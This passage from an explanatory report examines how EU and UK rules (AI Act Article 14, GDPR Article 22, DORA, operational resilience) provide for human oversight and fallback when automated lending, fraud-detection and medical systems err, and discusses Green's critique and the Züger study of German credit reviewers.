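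| 14(4)(d) | They must be able to ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system |
| 14(4)(e) | They must be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it |

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but being aware of the bias is a weak safeguard. The physicians in Lahore had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. A provider could satisfy clause 14(4)(b) with a warning and a training module. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

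Clause 14(4)(e) has a similar gap, because Article 14 does not cover how the service continues once someone has pressed the stop button.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That would bar managers from discouraging overrides, as the managers of Poland's employment advisers did. "Support" could include enough time for each case, though the act doesn't specify how much time or how many staff.

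### What the AI Act covers, and when

The act classifies AI that assesses an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, but expressly excludes AI that detects financial fraud. A bank that uses one model to refuse loans and another to block payments may therefore have a duty of oversight only for the loan model. The high-risk category also doesn't cover credit scoring of companies.

In medicine, the act lists systems for triaging emergency patients. It also covers AI in medical devices that an outside body must certify, including most software that reads scans. A general chatbot that someone at home asks about chest pain does not clearly fit either description.

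Software that runs entirely on rules written by people generally falls outside the AI Act's definition of AI. In lending, the German banks that Züger and colleagues studied used rule-based systems without machine learning, though some of their staff called these systems AI. A refusal by such a system can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR without falling under Article 14 of the AI Act.

The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring and emergency triage were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could therefore keep using an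 old model for years without having to meet these duties.

### Keeping the service running

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment companies and insurers since January 2025. A bank must identify its critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously harm its finances or the continuity of its services. It must set a target time for restoring each one and a limit on how much recent data it can lose. It must also test its continuity plans at least once a year, including a switch to backup systems. If an outside supplier supports a critical function, the bank needs a plan for leaving that supplier.

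Britain's rules took effect in March 2022, and banks had until March 2025 to show that they could meet them. Each bank must list its important business services, such as letting customers make payments, whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm. For each service it sets an impact tolerance, which is the maximum disruption it considers tolerable and must include a time limit. It then maps the people, processes, technology, premises and information that the service needs. Finally, it tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, including corrupted data, the loss of technology and the absence of key people.

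The failure of TSB's systems in April 2018 is the kind that the British rules are meant to contain. The bank moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not reach their accounts. Service did not return to normal until December, and regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The botched migration caused the failure, which had nothing to do with AI.

Neither set of rules requires staff who can work without the system. Suppose a bank allows 24 hours of disruption to its payments. If its engineers can switch to a second data centre in six hours, it stays within the limit even if nobody can process payments by hand. Relying on a second computer system instead of people makes sense for payments, but the rules also let the bank do this for lending, where a manual fallback is more practical.

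The rules also suit outages better than errors repeated across many cases. A model that wrongly refuses every self-employed applicant is still running, and the bank's records may show no disruption. Britain's corrupted-data scenario comes closest to this problem, but a mistyped threshold could cause such refusals without corrupting any data.

Many small lenders fall outside both regimes, because DORA does not generally cover lenders that are neither banks nor payment firms, and the British rules exclude most small consumer credit firms. A separate cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers European hospitals. It requires backups and continuity planning but likewise sets no minimum for work on paper.

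### What bank supervisors asked in 2026

Supervisors can ask for more than the rules spell out. By June 2026, American supervisors conducting routine examinations had asked banks about human oversight, kill switches, plans for failures and who has authority to intervene, according to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). They were gathering information under existing rules and had not set new ones.

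By October, three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking whether banks used Chinese AI, whether they had AI agents in their cyber defences, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) adds that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Both reports rely on unnamed sources because examinations are confidential.

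In one of its published requests, the ECB told every bank it supervises to submit a plan by the end of October for dealing with the risks of frontier AI, the most capable models. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) describes the threat mainly as faster and cheaper cyberattacks, and reports that more than 90% of these banks use AI. In August, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets had focused on the same threat when they called for stronger governance and resilience, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

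The ECB's latest annual review found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to Walker (2026) in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. In *Priorities & risks*, its supervisory priorities for 2027 to 2029, the ECB plans to press banks with unresolved material weaknesses to fix them faster.

Better recovery plans would help after a model failure as well as an attack, but a bank can restore its servers from a clean backup and still run the same badly calibrated credit model. The American questions about who can intervene come closer to addressing human backup. However, nobody has reported a supervisor asking banks to measure how many of the model's errors the people who can intervene catch.

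### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued that such laws wrongly assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. He surveyed 41 policies that relied on this assumption. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from experiments and field studies that people mostly cannot provide this oversight. They accept wrong advice, reject good advice, and sometimes override an algorithm in ways that increase unfairness.

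From this he drew a second criticism, that human oversight can legitimise a flawed system without making it safer. If lawmakers believe that a person will catch the errors, they may allow an agency to use an algorithm they would otherwise reject. The agency then appears careful, and frontline staff get the blame when something goes wrong.

Green wanted to shift the burden to the institution, but did not propose removing the people. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine the case, and the agency could not proceed without democratic approval.

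A bank supervisor could demand the same evidence from lenders, even though banks are not government agencies and no electorate votes on their credit models. For example, a lender might have to show every year that its reviewers catch at least 70% of planted errors at their normal workload. That requirement would be much harder to satisfy with a training module than Article 14's requirement that staff can "remain aware" of automation bias.

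The evidence from lending and medicine supports Green's demand for testing more strongly than it supports his general pessimism. Even experienced radiologists often followed wrong advice, but loan officers at the African bank caught false debts because they could check whether applicants had repaid. People seem most useful when they have information the system lacks, and least useful when they recheck the same data.

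Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepted much of Green's criticism but looked for ways to make overseers more reliable. He proposed treating them as fallible, much as a constitution treats officials, with limited terms, collective decisions and other people checking their work. Rebecca Crootof and colleagues gave another reply the same year in *Humans in the Loop*, which lists nine roles for people in automated decisions. Besides correcting errors, a person may take responsibility, slow a process down or treat the applicant with dignity. These are real benefits, but they do not correct a lender's mistaken refusal.

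### What makes review meaningful in consumer credit

Züger and colleagues studied what reviewers in German lending do in practice. They held a discussion with 13 experts, then interviewed 19 people from lenders, credit and debt counselling, SCHUFA, the financial regulator and other organisations.

The lending systems they describe show a traffic light. Green means that the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan. Red means that the adviser should reject it, though advisers can depart from this in special circumstances. Yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who can consider additional information and decide largely independently of the system. An applicant is therefore more likely to get a real review if the light is yellow.

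Some of the most useful interventions happened outside the traffic-light system. One bank processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave because the software could not represent their situation. Another interviewee described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money would easily cover the gap, but the system treated him as having no income.

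Experience could also lead to bad lending decisions. An adviser recalled colleagues turning down a sound business customer because another of the bank's customers in the same industry had once defaulted.

The study identifies 14 factors that influence front-desk advisers, risk analysts and the systems they use. These factors include how much discretion reviewers have, whether bonuses reward loan volume or accuracy, and what happens to staff who overrule the system and turn out to be wrong. Employees who fear punishment for a bad override will probably follow the system's recommendation. Many interviewees also misunderstood how their system worked and overestimated its abilities, which makes it harder to know when to doubt it.

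Züger and colleagues recommend that staff and applicants understand how the decision process works, that systems refer uncertain cases to people, and that staff be able to bypass the system in unusual cases. They also warn that if an online application form has no free-text box and the lender offers no adviser to call, only the applicant can prevent an error, usually without knowing which answers matter.

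The study partly answers Green by identifying conditions that a law could require and an inspector could check. But it has no data on defaults or wrongful refusals, so it cannot show that reviewers working under those conditions make better decisions. About half of the interviewees worked for lenders and may have had reasons to praise human judgement. The researchers call for comparisons between full automation and partial human oversight.

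### One refused loan

Suppose the man with the severance payment applies online for a €12,000 car loan and the software refuses him within seconds. Under Article 22 he can demand that a person review the case, and the consumer credit directive gives him a similar right even if an adviser confirmed the refusal. The lender should be able to tell him that the missing monthly income was decisive. He can then send his severance agreement and pension notice.

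The applicant has a right to a review but not to a loan. If the reviewer merely re-enters the same figures, the system will reject the application again. The review helps only if the reviewer can consider the severance money and approve the loan even if the form has no field for that money.

From December 2027, the AI Act could require the lender to have trained staff with the authority to override the refusal, if the software counts as AI and is new or significantly changed. The act does not apply if the software is a set of fixed rules. The resilience rules do not help the applicant either, because the lender's service was working normally.

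### One frozen account

A European shopkeeper sells a refrigerator to someone paying with stolen money, and her bank's fraud software freezes her account. She needs the money the next day to buy stock. The freeze probably affects her seriously enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but the bank may argue that fraud or money-laundering law authorises it. If it does, her right to a human review depends on the safeguards in that law. Rules against alerting suspects may also prevent the bank from explaining the freeze.

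An EU anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from July 2027 will require meaningful human intervention when a bank uses automation to decide whether to keep a customer. This should protect customers whose accounts the bank wants to close, but it is less clear that the requirement covers temporary freezes.

If a fraud-detection system freezes a customer's account, the AI Act's duty of oversight for credit scoring would not help her, because it excludes fraud detection. The resilience rules would not help either, since one frozen account does not disrupt a bank's payment service. If the same fault froze 7,000 accounts, the bank might have to treat it as a disruption, and she would benefit from whatever fallback the bank had prepared.

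Even if Article 22 applies, the GDPR gives the bank up to a month to respond to her request, or up to three months in complex cases. That is far longer than the one working day Thai officials promised innocent customers after the 2025 freezes.
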